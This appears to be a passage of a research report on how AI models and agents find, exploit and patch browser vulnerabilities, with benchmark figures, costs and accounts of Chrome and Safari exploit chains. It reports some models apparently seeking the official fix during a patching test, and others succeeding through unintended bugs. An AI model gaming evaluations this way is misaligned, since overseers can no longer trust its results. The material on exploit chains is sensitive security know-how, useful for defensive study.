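| Cost per bug | $316 | $149 |

With a budget of about $1,000 each, the single-agent design found eight bugs and the four-agent design found three, because the single agent could get through twice as many starting points. These counts include bugs of any kind, so finding a vulnerability would cost more. The counts are too small to show which design is better.

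The old bugs themselves appeared to help. On similar budgets, the agents found three bugs with them and one without them at the model's highest reasoning-effort setting, two and one at the middle setting, and four and none at the lowest.

Chance had a large effect on all these results. Park and Yun took 21 bugs that the agents had already found and ran each search five more times. The best version of the system found 15 of them again at least once, but succeeded in only 32 of the 105 runs (30%). An agent that fails to report a bug may therefore still be capable of finding it. Big Sleep is a different system, but if its daily reviews are similarly unpredictable, that would be another reason to think its overlap with Fuzzilli is larger than it appears in the issue tracker.

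Agents also differ in which bugs they find. Big Sleep had found the Maglev bug that AFuzz started from, but the related bug in Turboshaft remained until AFuzz found it. AFuzz also used old V8 bugs to find bugs in other browsers' engines. Starting from 100 V8 bugs for each engine, it found 5 bugs in SpiderMonkey, one of them a duplicate, and 14 in JavaScriptCore.

### Models that help a fuzzer

Other researchers still search with a fuzzer but use a language model to improve its guidance. Running a model on every test program would be far too slow, but a model can help choose what the fuzzer should look for while the fuzzer runs at full speed.

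*State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (2026) presents a system of this kind called StateLens. Most fuzzers measure edge coverage, which records the jumps a program makes between pieces of code but cannot distinguish two runs that make the same jumps with different data. StateLens uses a model to guide where extra recording code is added to the engine, so that the fuzzer can also track the engine's internal state. In the Turboshaft example, a fuzzer that tracked the number of inputs could keep programs with larger jump tables because that number grew, even though they reached no new code. StateLens found 68 bugs in six JavaScript engines, at least 35 of them with security implications.

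Ganguly and Menzies (2025), in *From Coverage to Causes*, also argue that coverage is a weak guide, because fuzzers spend much of their time on low-risk programs and often ignore dangerous ones that reach no new code. Their method uses a language model and past vulnerabilities to identify a small set of warning signs in a program's code and in its behaviour while running. Like AFuzz, it learns from old bugs, but it uses them to choose among test programs, whereas AFuzz uses each old bug to form a new theory.

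The most direct evidence that combining language models with fuzzers can outperform either method alone comes from Java programs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* tested language-model agents together with Jazzer, a Java fuzzer, and found seven vulnerabilities in its benchmark that neither found alone. The agents were good at producing input with the right structure, such as a valid ZIP archive with a harmful file inside, while the fuzzer could try millions of variations per second. A similar combination could work for JavaScript engines, which also reject badly formed input and contain bugs that depend on exact values, but the size of the gain can't be estimated from seven cases in a Java benchmark.

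## Why did this begin to work only in 2025 and 2026?

Browser makers were using language models for security work in 2023, but at first the models only assisted older tools. Google says Chrome's security team developed ways that year of using language models to improve the coverage and speed of its fuzzers. For example, a model can write the short program that passes a fuzzer's inputs to a particular library. This job suited early models because their mistakes did little harm. If the model's code was poor, the fuzzer found nothing new, and nobody had to read a false report.

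In its early audits, Mozilla had models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 search for bugs themselves, but they produced too many false positives to be practical. Vo writes that Mozilla also spent months on reports from people who had pasted Firefox code into chatbots. In both cases the model could only read the code, so it could not test whether a suspected bug was real.

### Naptime

In mid-2023, Google's Project Zero began building Naptime, a system that gave a model the tools of a human researcher (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The model could look up functions and their callers, run Python scripts to build complicated inputs, and use a debugger to stop the target program and inspect its memory. When the model reported success, a controller checked whether the program, which ran with AddressSanitizer, had really crashed. Naptime had most of the parts of the harness that Mozilla built in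 2026.

Glazunov and Brand tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta made of small artificial programs with memory errors. Meta had shown each model a whole source file and accepted only a final answer, with no written reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta concluded that they were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence. Glazunov and Brand thought the format was unrealistically hard, since a human researcher would test an idea and correct it. They ran the same models with Meta's prompt and then in Naptime. These are the average scores on the buffer overflow tests with 20 attempts at each, where 1.00 is a perfect score:

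| | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The tools barely helped the weaker model, and the stronger model was barely better without them. Glazunov and Brand explain that a model has to make many tool calls in sequence, and that smaller models struggled to get all of them right in one run. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Naptime allowed up to 16 steps. If a run needs all 16 to succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the whole run succeeds with probability p¹⁶:

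| Success at each step | Success of the whole run |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 3% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 85% |

Real agents can recover from a bad step, so the true curve is less steep. Still, steady improvement in models could look sudden to someone who counts only finished bugs.

The weaker models did poorly partly because the prompt did not tell them they needed to exploit a memory error. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly, so the table probably understates how much the tools could help it.

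On a harder set of tests, where the model had to crash a program, Naptime's tools made less difference. Some of these tests had an easy solution that Meta had not intended. With that solution removed, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.32 without the tools and 0.55 with them. Every test also contained a bug that the model could reach from the command line, whereas much of real security research is finding where to look. Glazunov and Brand wrote that the tools needed to improve substantially before they would have a meaningful effect on researchers' daily work.

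### Big Sleep's first finds

Naptime developed into Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In early October 2024, the team reported its first vulnerability in real software to the developers of SQLite, a widely used database engine. The bug was a stack buffer underflow, in which a program accesses memory before the start of a buffer on the stack. Project Zero considered it exploitable, and the developers fixed it the same day.

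The security news site SC Media reported that the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from an earlier SQLite vulnerability. It was asked to look for a similar bug in newer code. People had therefore given it a reason to look in one place rather than another, which was part of what Naptime's tests left out. Finding one bug this way is a much smaller task than searching a browser.

In 2025, Big Sleep found bugs in V8 and in Chrome's graphics code, which shows that an agent could find bugs in browser code. Google's history of the work gives no count, so it is unclear how often the agent found them.

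That same year, Heelan found a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, without a harness. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes using only OpenAI's o3 model, with no tools or agent software. Heelan had already been auditing the same component, a file-sharing server, and had found other bugs in it. Heelan therefore did work that a harness would otherwise do, such as choosing the code. The model still found a new bug by reading that code, which is evidence that models had improved independently of their tools.

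Maintainers noticed the change early in 2026. Willison, a technology blogger, quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel saying "something happened a month ago, and the world switched" from obviously wrong AI reports to real ones. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, described a flood of reports, many of them really good. These reports came from many people with different setups, so one company's harness can't explain them. But all of these people might have benefited from better general-purpose agents as well as better models.

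### Model or harness?

Mozilla's experience suggests that both the model and the harness mattered. Its harness was already finding serious bugs with Claude Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview then improved every stage of the pipeline. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead gives the model and the harness roughly equal credit, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*.

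That figure is an estimate, and the Naptime scores show why a measured one would be hard to define. Suppose a team starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's prompt, which scores 0.19. There are two ways to reach GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime:

| Order of the improvements | Gain from the tools | Gain from the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools first, then the better model | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Better model first, then the tools | 0.80 | 0.01 |
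| Average | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Whichever improvement comes second appears to account for nearly all of the gain. The average happens to match Grinstead's estimate for Firefox, but four scores from a benchmark of small programs can't confirm it.

The main thing missing in 2024 was probably a model that could use bug-finding tools reliably over a long search. AddressSanitizer and Mozilla's fuzzing tools were years old by 2026. Naptime had combined a sanitizer, a debugger and repeated attempts in 2024, but its builders still found the models inadequate for real work. Harnesses had improved by 2026, with better ways to choose files and reject faked crashes, but a basic bug-finding harness needed little more than one prompt to a ready-made coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

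In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin uses Mozilla's monthly totals to try to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. Fixes rose from about 25 a month to about 65 with Opus 4.6 and the new harness, and Mythos Preview alone then accounted for 271 in April. Wiblin concludes that the harness and Mythos Preview were both large factors. This is a reasonable rough reading, but the rise to 65 can't be credited to the harness alone, because Opus 4.6 was also new. Some of the fixes came from Anthropic's researchers, who had their own setup.

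Comparing the 22 vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6 with the 271 bugs from Mythos Preview is even less informative, because the team, the harness and the counting method changed along with the model. Any mixture of these changes could have produced the twelvefold difference.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises the question of whether better models or more spending explain the rise in published vulnerabilities across the software industry. Across 21 large organisations, published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the arrival of Mythos Preview, but also with Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits for organisations to use its models on security. With that much funding, earlier models might have found many of the same bugs.

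The curl maintainers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms. Stenberg saw no evidence that it was better at finding issues than the earlier tools. This was a hard test because those tools had already caught the easier bugs, but the result suggests that they were already strong on curl's code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery may mostly be fewer false positives and better judgement of severity.

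### CyberGym

A benchmark can compare models under more controlled conditions than two searches of Firefox can, because every model gets the same bugs. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. For each one, the agent receives a description of the vulnerability and the source code from before the fix. It must write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one, which shows that the input triggers the intended bug.

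Anthropic writes that language models' scores on this benchmark rose from under 20% at the beginning of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. depthfirst's *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, TechSpot gives those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the benchmark tracker LLM Stats lists the score for GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The security company TrendAI published the August results, including its own.

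| System | Reported | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands, a general coding agent | June 2025 | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | About 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 66.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | 83.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | June 2026 | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 84.5% |
| TrendAI's system | August 2026 | 97.0% |

The harness changed as well as the model. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's improvement over the benchmark's original results to "more effective scaffolding" (a better harness). TrendAI says the leading systems all use the same frontier models and differ only in the engineering around them. The reported score for a single model can also change. Epoch AI uses a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, from a later Anthropic document, which cuts the gap to Mythos Preview from 16.5 percentage points to about 9.

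The top scores are also less informative than they seem. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the bug. The instructions also don't make clear that only the described bug counts. If any crash is accepted, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time, so some of their remaining failures are cases where they crashed the program through a different bug. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially no longer useful for distinguishing the best models.

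CyberGym also gives the agent a description of the bug, so most of the search is already done. A high score shows that a model can turn a known bug into a working test case, the skill it would need to satisfy Mozilla's harness, but not that it would have suspected the bug without the description. The newer benchmark *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) addresses this by requiring agents to identify the vulnerability, trigger it and write a fix. Its 920 tasks come from real projects with a median of 1,811 files and 613,227 lines of code, much smaller than a browser.

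Anthropic has a private test that is closer to discovery, because the models have to find the bugs themselves. The company regularly runs its models on roughly a thousand open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8 and 80% for the later Mythos 5. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is clear, but much smaller than twelve to one. These percentages can hide differences on the hardest bugs, because shallow and deep crashes both count as successes.

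There appears to be no equivalent test of discovery for browser code, in which two models search the same version of Firefox or Chrome with the same harness and budget. Park and Yun instead kept the model fixed and changed the harness on V8. On equal budgets, their simpler design found more bugs, though the numbers were small. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that stronger models found more vulnerabilities in Linux, which is consistent with the private test.

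### The same bugs given to smaller models

After Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's work, AISLE, a company that has searched open-source software with AI since mid-2025, tested whether smaller models could find the same bugs. If they could, frontier models would matter less than the publicity suggested. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes the test. AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, gave the relevant pieces of code to a range of smaller and open models, and even some small open models recognised several of the vulnerabilities.

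The essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE told the models where to look and what kind of vulnerability to look for, and gave them hints. This removed much of the difficulty, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a browser has 200,000 functions, ten of which contain a bug, and a small model recognises nine of the ten but also wrongly flags 5% of the functions without bugs. The model scores 90% when it is shown only the faulty functions, but when it is run on the whole browser, its nine correct reports are mixed in with about 10,000 false ones.

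A harness could discard the false reports by requiring a crash, but the small model would then have to write a working test case for each real bug, a skill it doesn't need for recognising a bug in a short extract. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a commenter argued that smaller models have much higher false-positive rates and would need extensive skilled work to match Mythos Preview.

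In a discussion of the essay, Fort replied that the tests with tiny models were "toy experiments" and separate from AISLE's actual searches, which had found unknown vulnerabilities in heavily tested programs. AISLE says it has reported 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and five in curl. Those discoveries are good evidence that a team without Mythos Preview could find serious bugs, but not that the tiny models could have found them.

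The evidence is stronger for larger open-weight models. McIntosh (2026), in *To the Frontier and Back Again*, first used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a memory error in a Windows service. The search took 76 minutes, with about an hour spent setting up tools and only 13 minutes reading code. McIntosh then repeated the search with open-weight models. GLM found the bug unaided, most of the others found it after a nudge, and most built a working proof of concept. McIntosh already knew the bug by then, which makes it easier to judge when a model needs a nudge, so GLM's unaided result is the most informative.

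There is also one report about a browser. In *Project Glasswing*, Crosley discusses a post by Anthropic and writes that GLM-5.3, a later open-weight model that anyone can download, discovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser. A researcher led that session, so it is unclear how much of the search the model did alone. Still, by late 2026, finding browser bugs no longer required access to the best private models, though that access probably still made it cheaper and more reliable.

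### What a search costs

Better models can make a search cheaper even if they cost more to run, because

cost per bug = cost of one run ÷ chance that a run finds a bug.

If a run costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, each bug costs $20,000. At one in fifty, it costs $1,000.

In the largest published search with a stated cost, a single run of OpenAI's system found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take full control of a computer. The computing cost was $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). This includes confirming each bug, building an exploit and writing a patch, so finding the bugs alone would have cost less.

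Anthropic spent much less per run on OpenBSD, and Park and Yun spent much less per bug in V8, but most of those runs found nothing important and many of those bugs had no effect on security. Neither Mozilla nor Google gives a cost per bug in its account of its own search.

Mozilla's top reward of $20,000 for a sandbox escape is more than 15 times OpenAI's average computing cost per Linux kernel bug. A browser bug may well cost more to find than a kernel bug, and the computing cost excludes pay for the engineers who build the harness and review the fixes. Even if each browser bug cost several times as much as a Linux bug, a company could afford to search for hundreds of them.

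## Can the models turn the bugs they find into attacks?

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could find vulnerabilities in Firefox but almost never exploit them, even with the sandbox removed. By October, two companies had announced exploit chains, built with newer models, that ran code outside Chrome's sandbox.

### Why a crash is not yet an attack

In the slideshow example, a test page that stops a sanitizer build is enough for Mozilla to fix the bug. That page is of little use to an attacker because it only makes the browser fail. An exploit has to keep an ordinary copy of the browser running and make it do something the attacker chose, such as copying a file. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows that a bug is reproducible or reachable, but not that anyone could do harm with it.

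Finding a bug and building an exploit also give an agent different feedback. An agent looking for bugs succeeds as soon as the program crashes. When an agent is building an exploit, a crash usually means that an attempt went wrong, and many intermediate steps must work before the attack achieves anything.

A full attack on Chrome also usually needs a chain of bugs. Suppose an attacker knows five bugs that corrupt memory in V8, four that escape the V8 sandbox and three that escape the renderer, and that they all fit together. That gives

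5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible chains.

If Google fixes all three renderer escapes, none of the 60 chains works, but if it fixes only two, 20 still work. Defenders can therefore stop many attacks without finding every bug, but to stop them all they have to remove every usable bug of at least one kind.

### Opus 4.6 and the defenders' advantage

After the two-week search of Firefox, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to exploit them. The model worked in a virtual machine with a task verifier. An attempt counted as a success only if the exploit read and wrote a file on the target system, as a real attacker might. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit*, report about 350 attempts.

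The attempts cost about $4,000 in total, and two of them, or about 0.6%, produced a working exploit. Both exploits worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed several defences, most importantly the sandbox. The researchers called them "crude" and wrote that Firefox's layers of defence would have been effective against them.

From this, Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that Claude was much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding a bug cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. They inferred that defenders had the advantage. A defender can fix a bug as soon as a model finds it, while an attacker still has to exploit it, which is most of the work. They warned that the gap was unlikely to last very long and urged developers to use the time they had.

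The trial measured what the model could do alone, but a real attacker can help it. In April, Mohan Pedhapati of the security company Hacktron spent roughly 20 hours and about $2,283 guiding Claude Opus to a working exploit chain, according to VPNCentral's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. The target was an outdated copy of Chromium inside the chat program Discord, which was easier to attack than a current browser. The result still suggests that the March success rate understated what a skilled person could do with a model of that generation.

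### Mythos Preview on the same Firefox bugs

A month after the March report, Carlini and colleagues published results from a repeat of the trial with Claude Mythos Preview. The model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two for Opus 4.6. In another 29 attempts, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, but did not complete an exploit.

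The model again started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found, this time in Firefox 147. Its target was the JavaScript engine inside a program that imitated a content process but lacked the process sandbox and Firefox's other added defences. Success meant reading a secret and copying it to another location. The crashes fell into 50 categories, so the model must have exploited some of the same bugs repeatedly to reach 181 successes.

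Two academic benchmarks tested Mythos Preview on other software. ExploitGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions, contains 898 fixed vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source projects. For each one, the model gets the source code, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. In the main test, the model had two hours per task, and defences such as the V8 sandbox were switched off.

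ExploitBench, built by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 fixed bugs in V8 with the V8 sandbox on. For each bug, the model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixed the bug. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the model has gained. The highest is running any code in the V8 process, which Cheng and colleagues compare to taking control of an entire browser tab.

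| Test | Defences | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox 147, successful attempts | Process sandbox and others off | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, out of 898 vulnerabilities | Off | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, out of 41 vulnerabilities | V8 sandbox on | 0 | 21 |

The ExploitGym row counts only attacks that used the intended vulnerability. Mythos Preview broke into another 69 targets in some other way, and Opus 4.6 into another 21. The ExploitBench figure combines up to six attempts at each bug, three of them with extra prompts about how much of the budget remained, so it does not mean that half of single attempts succeed. No other model in that test fully exploited any bug with the standard harness, though one fully exploited two with a proprietary harness.

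Mythos Preview's lead is too large and too consistent to be an accident of the Firefox test. ExploitBench also required the model to get past one of the defences that real users have, which the Firefox test did not. But all three tests gave the model a known bug, and none required it to escape a browser's process sandbox, so they don't show whether a model could help find and combine all the parts of an attack on a current browser.

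### XBOW's Chrome chain

XBOW builds AI agents for security testing. Between 2 and 7 August 2026, its researchers and agents combined three previously unknown vulnerabilities in Chrome for Windows into an attack. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes as a public model.

*Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes an attack in which a web page used three vulnerabilities to open the computer's Calculator program from a beta version of Chrome. The first was in one of V8's compilers. The second was in the decoder for animated WebP images and allowed an escape from the V8 sandbox. The third was in Chrome's crash handler, which runs outside the renderer's sandbox. Researchers often use Calculator as a harmless stand-in because an attacker who can start it could generally start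 a hostile program instead.

Google reproduced the exploit, fixed all three bugs and paid XBOW $250,000. This was the first full-chain reward under rules Google introduced in April. Using the model cost roughly $40,000, not including the researchers' pay.

People did a substantial part of the work. They split it into a separate search for each part of the chain instead of asking one agent for a complete exploit. According to Dolan-Gavitt, XBOW's researchers chose the targets, supplied context, challenged the agents' results, redirected searches and decided which parts to join. The agents read source code, tested theories and developed the exploits for each stage. The team also prepared alternative parts so that it could replace one without rebuilding the rest.

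The number of people this took is less clear. Dolan-Gavitt refers to "researchers", but XBOW's press release, which 中央社 carried in Chinese as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), refers to a single researcher working with the agents. One person may have run the campaign while colleagues advised.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months to build a full Chrome chain, or 24 to 36 months of one person's work. XBOW's first submission took two months. What the team learned then may have helped it build the later chain in six days, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to the model alone. Even so, a team that can build a chain in a week has time to start again when Google happens to fix one of the bugs the chain uses.

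### Anthropic's Chrome and Safari chains

On 27 October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described five attacks that an unreleased research model had built over the preceding months, two of them against browsers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) describes what the attacks do and the conditions they require.

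| | Chrome chain | Safari chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the attack achieves | Runs code on the computer, outside the sandbox | Lets a website read data from other sites where the user is signed in |
| What the victim does | Opens a web page | Opens a web page |
| Fixed in | Chrome 156, 20 October | iOS and iPadOS 26.5.2, 29 June |

The Chrome chain used four vulnerabilities. The exploit used two of them to get through V8 and the V8 sandbox and take control of the renderer. A race condition then exposed information about the browser process, and a use-after-free in Chrome's sign-in feature let the exploit run code outside the renderer's sandbox. On a Mac running an ordinary copy of Chrome, the exploit opened Calculator within seconds of the page loading.

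The stated effect of the Safari result was to expose data from other websites, such as a user's email or bank account, rather than to run programs on the device. For many victims that would be just as serious, so a browser attack can succeed without escaping the sandbox.

Anthropic wrote that the work needed only "initial prompting" and "little human involvement". The Hacker News points out that the company did not break down what a person did at each step, which makes the model's independence harder to judge than the exploits. Google's release notes credit the discovery of some of the bugs fixed in Chrome to "Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, assisted by Claude", but a credit line doesn't reliably show who did what. XBOW's account explains the division of labour more clearly, and people made many of the important decisions in that work.

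The Chrome chain was also not a single lucky combination of bugs, because Anthropic had reported many other serious ones. By the release of Chrome 156, Google had fixed 62 vulnerabilities from those reports, all rated critical or high. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, the part of an attack chain that the browser's design is meant to make rare.

### How long the advantage lasted

The March inference depended on models being much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them. Anthropic's own models closed most of that gap in the Firefox trial within about a month. The trial was still run with the sandbox removed, so in April it was reasonable to argue that models could not yet build complete attacks. XBOW's chain refuted that argument in August. Apple's fix date suggests that Anthropic's research model had found the Safari flaws by the end of June, less than four months after the March report.

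Ben Asher and colleagues were therefore right about Opus 4.6 working alone and about the gap closing soon. By the autumn, developers could no longer rely on models being bad at turning bugs into attacks. Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available in 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, XBOW used a public model to help build a full exploit chain, though experts directed the model.

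Exploiting a browser can still take more work than finding one of its bugs. XBOW's $40,000 paid for searching for several kinds of bug, writing exploits for each stage and joining them together. A maintainer can fix a use-after-free without writing or joining any exploits. This saves defenders work, but it helps users only if the fix reaches them before an attacker finishes the exploit. Attackers can also skip the search by studying published fixes. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

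Defenders' remaining advantage depends on getting strong models before attackers do and using them faster. Companies help by limiting access to the models. In both cases announced in October, the researchers reported the bugs to the browser makers, who fixed them. If attackers with the same skills had found the bugs instead, Google and Apple would have had to discover them on their own.

### Reliability and attacks outside the laboratory

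An exploit that works in a demonstration may fail on another computer. A browser's memory layout varies between runs, and a different browser version or operating system can change the conditions an exploit depends on. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one attempt, which makes stability important for exploits that people buy and sell.

Chaining makes this harder because every stage has to work, as with the steps of a Naptime run. If four independent stages each worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time. The 90% figure is hypothetical, and successful demonstrations on particular machines do not establish the real rates.

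Some evidence suggests that models can make exploits more reliable. ExploitBench repeats its higher-level checks with memory arranged in different random ways, so an exploit that works by luck in one arrangement will not pass. For one V8 vulnerability from 2023, the publicly known exploits depended partly on chance, but Mythos Preview produced one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex. This result covers only one bug in one engine, not the rest of a browser exploit chain.

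XBOW says nobody used the three bugs in its chain against Chrome users, and Anthropic built its exploit chains in a laboratory. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes real intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar AI agent frameworks, originally made for penetration testing, to work faster than people can. But breaking into an organisation's network does not require a new browser exploit, so these cases do not show that criminals or governments have used models to build browser exploit chains.

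The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because attackers keep valuable exploits secret and defenders who catch one may be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it.

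## Can the fixes reach users before attackers use them?

A fix in a browser's source code does not protect users until the browser maker releases it and users restart the browser. When Mozilla announced its 271 bugs in April 2026, Schneier on Security published a post agreeing that the technology favours defenders, "assuming the defenders can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". In October, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, tested that assumption. They used a freely available model to attack six successive Firefox releases, with the help of fixes Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

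### From report to restart

Suppose the slideshow bug from earlier were in Chrome. Google divides the life of such a bug into five steps.

| Step | What happens to the slideshow bug | How long it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | A test page crashes a sanitizer build | Up to many years after the mistake |
| Triage | Google confirms the crash, rates it and assigns it | Minutes to hours |
| Fix | A developer changes the pointer and another reviews the change | Often a day or so |
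| Release | Google puts the fix into the version most people use | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks |
| Restart | The user closes Chrome and opens it again | Up to the user |

The durations for triage and fixing are rough guesses. Google puts the total time for triage, fixing, testing and release at one to two days. That presumably applies to urgent bugs, because an ordinary change takes weeks to get from the main copy of Chrome's code to the Stable channel, the version most people run. To avoid that wait, Google copies serious security fixes directly into the current Stable version and watches for new crashes. Chrome then downloads the update in the background, but the old code keeps running until the user restarts Chrome.

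Mozilla also used to take a long time to release fixes. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine from early 2026 and found a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in the public source code and its release.

For an old bug, discovery is by far the longest stage, but a day of delay is more dangerous once the fix is public. During the 15 years when nobody had noticed the `<legend>` bug, attackers had no particular reason to look there. After the fix is published, anyone who reads it knows where the mistake was.

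### The people and agents who fix the bugs

Anthropic's first batch of reports already strained Mozilla. Brian Grinstead told Axios in March that Mozilla had to "mobilize as sort of an incident response" to triage more than 100 bugs and fix most of them, and it pulled in several engineering teams. Fixing the later bugs from Mozilla's own pipeline was a much bigger job. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla wrote of "a lot of work and long days".

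Mozilla fixed around 550 security bugs from February to April, or roughly five for each of those contributors. Writing the fix is a small part of the work on each bug. Somebody also has to review the fix, test it, and check which older versions of Firefox have the same bug. If the older code is different, a developer has to write another version of the fix for it. Few open-source projects could find 100 people to do this work.

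Google has automated much of its triage. The system first discards spam, duplicates and reports that do not clearly describe a vulnerability. If a report includes a proof of concept, the system runs it on the affected operating systems and versions of Chrome, and attaches details such as the list of functions that were running when Chrome crashed. It then records when the bug entered the code and how severe it is, and sends the report to the developer responsible. Developers can change the severity rating.

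Google estimates that this saves developers hundreds of hours each month, though it says the figure is hard to measure precisely. The estimate is plausible, since 400 reports a month at half an hour each would take 200 hours.

Another agent proposes several possible fixes, and a critic agent chooses among them. The two then go back and forth, like a programmer and a reviewer, until the code works and follows Chromium's style rules. Further agents write tests and make sure they run on every platform Chrome supports, which Google says can save a developer weeks of work. A developer reviews the result.

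Google's account gives no acceptance rate for these fixes, so it is unclear whether developers use most of them unchanged or rewrite most of them.

### Testing a fix that a model wrote

Anthropic's minimum checks for a patch are that the original test case no longer triggers the bug and that the program's existing tests still pass, but a bad patch can pass both. In the slideshow example, the page calls `removeSlideAt` while the browser is still using the slide. A model might patch `removeSlideAt` so that it can't remove a slide during the "slidechange" event. The test page then stops crashing, and the existing tests pass unless one of them removes a slide during that event. But if the page can also call `clearSlides`, which removes every slide at once, that function still frees the slide too early. Holding the slide with a strong pointer in `nextSlide` would fix both cases, because it corrects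 the code that made the wrong assumption.

This happens with real bugs too. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* has a separate category for patches that compile, pass the tests and stop the crash, but do not correctly fix the vulnerability. People had to identify these by hand. In an earlier evaluation that the paper cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly fixed 33 of 63 vulnerabilities, with a "semantic correctness rate" of about 62%. If that rate is the share of patches passing the automated checks that were correct, about 53 patches passed and about 20 of those were wrong. Team Atlanta found steady progress between 2025 and 2026, so newer models should do better.

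### 1Password's six difficult bugs

The password-manager company 1Password got poor results in a larger test of newer models. It asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software (*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, 2026).

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, the accompanying paper by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, explains how they chose the six vulnerabilities. Each had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so its fix was unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each also needed a complicated fix, covering several files, functions or paths through the code. One, a use-after-free in Chrome's code for giving web pages access to files on a Mac, allowed a sandbox escape if the user took certain actions. The others were in Linux, a mail server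 and three other programs.

The researchers varied how the models worked. In one arrangement a model wrote a patch in a single attempt, in another it could improve the patch using a validator, and in the third it explored freely. They also wrote nine prompts for each bug, some with correct information about the cause or the right fix and some with wrong information. Each model produced 20 patches for every combination, which gives

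2 models × 6 bugs × 3 arrangements × 9 prompts × 20 = 6,480 patches.

They left out 400 attempts in which the model appeared to have looked for the official fix. These are the results for the other 6,080:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the vulnerability without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed it but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
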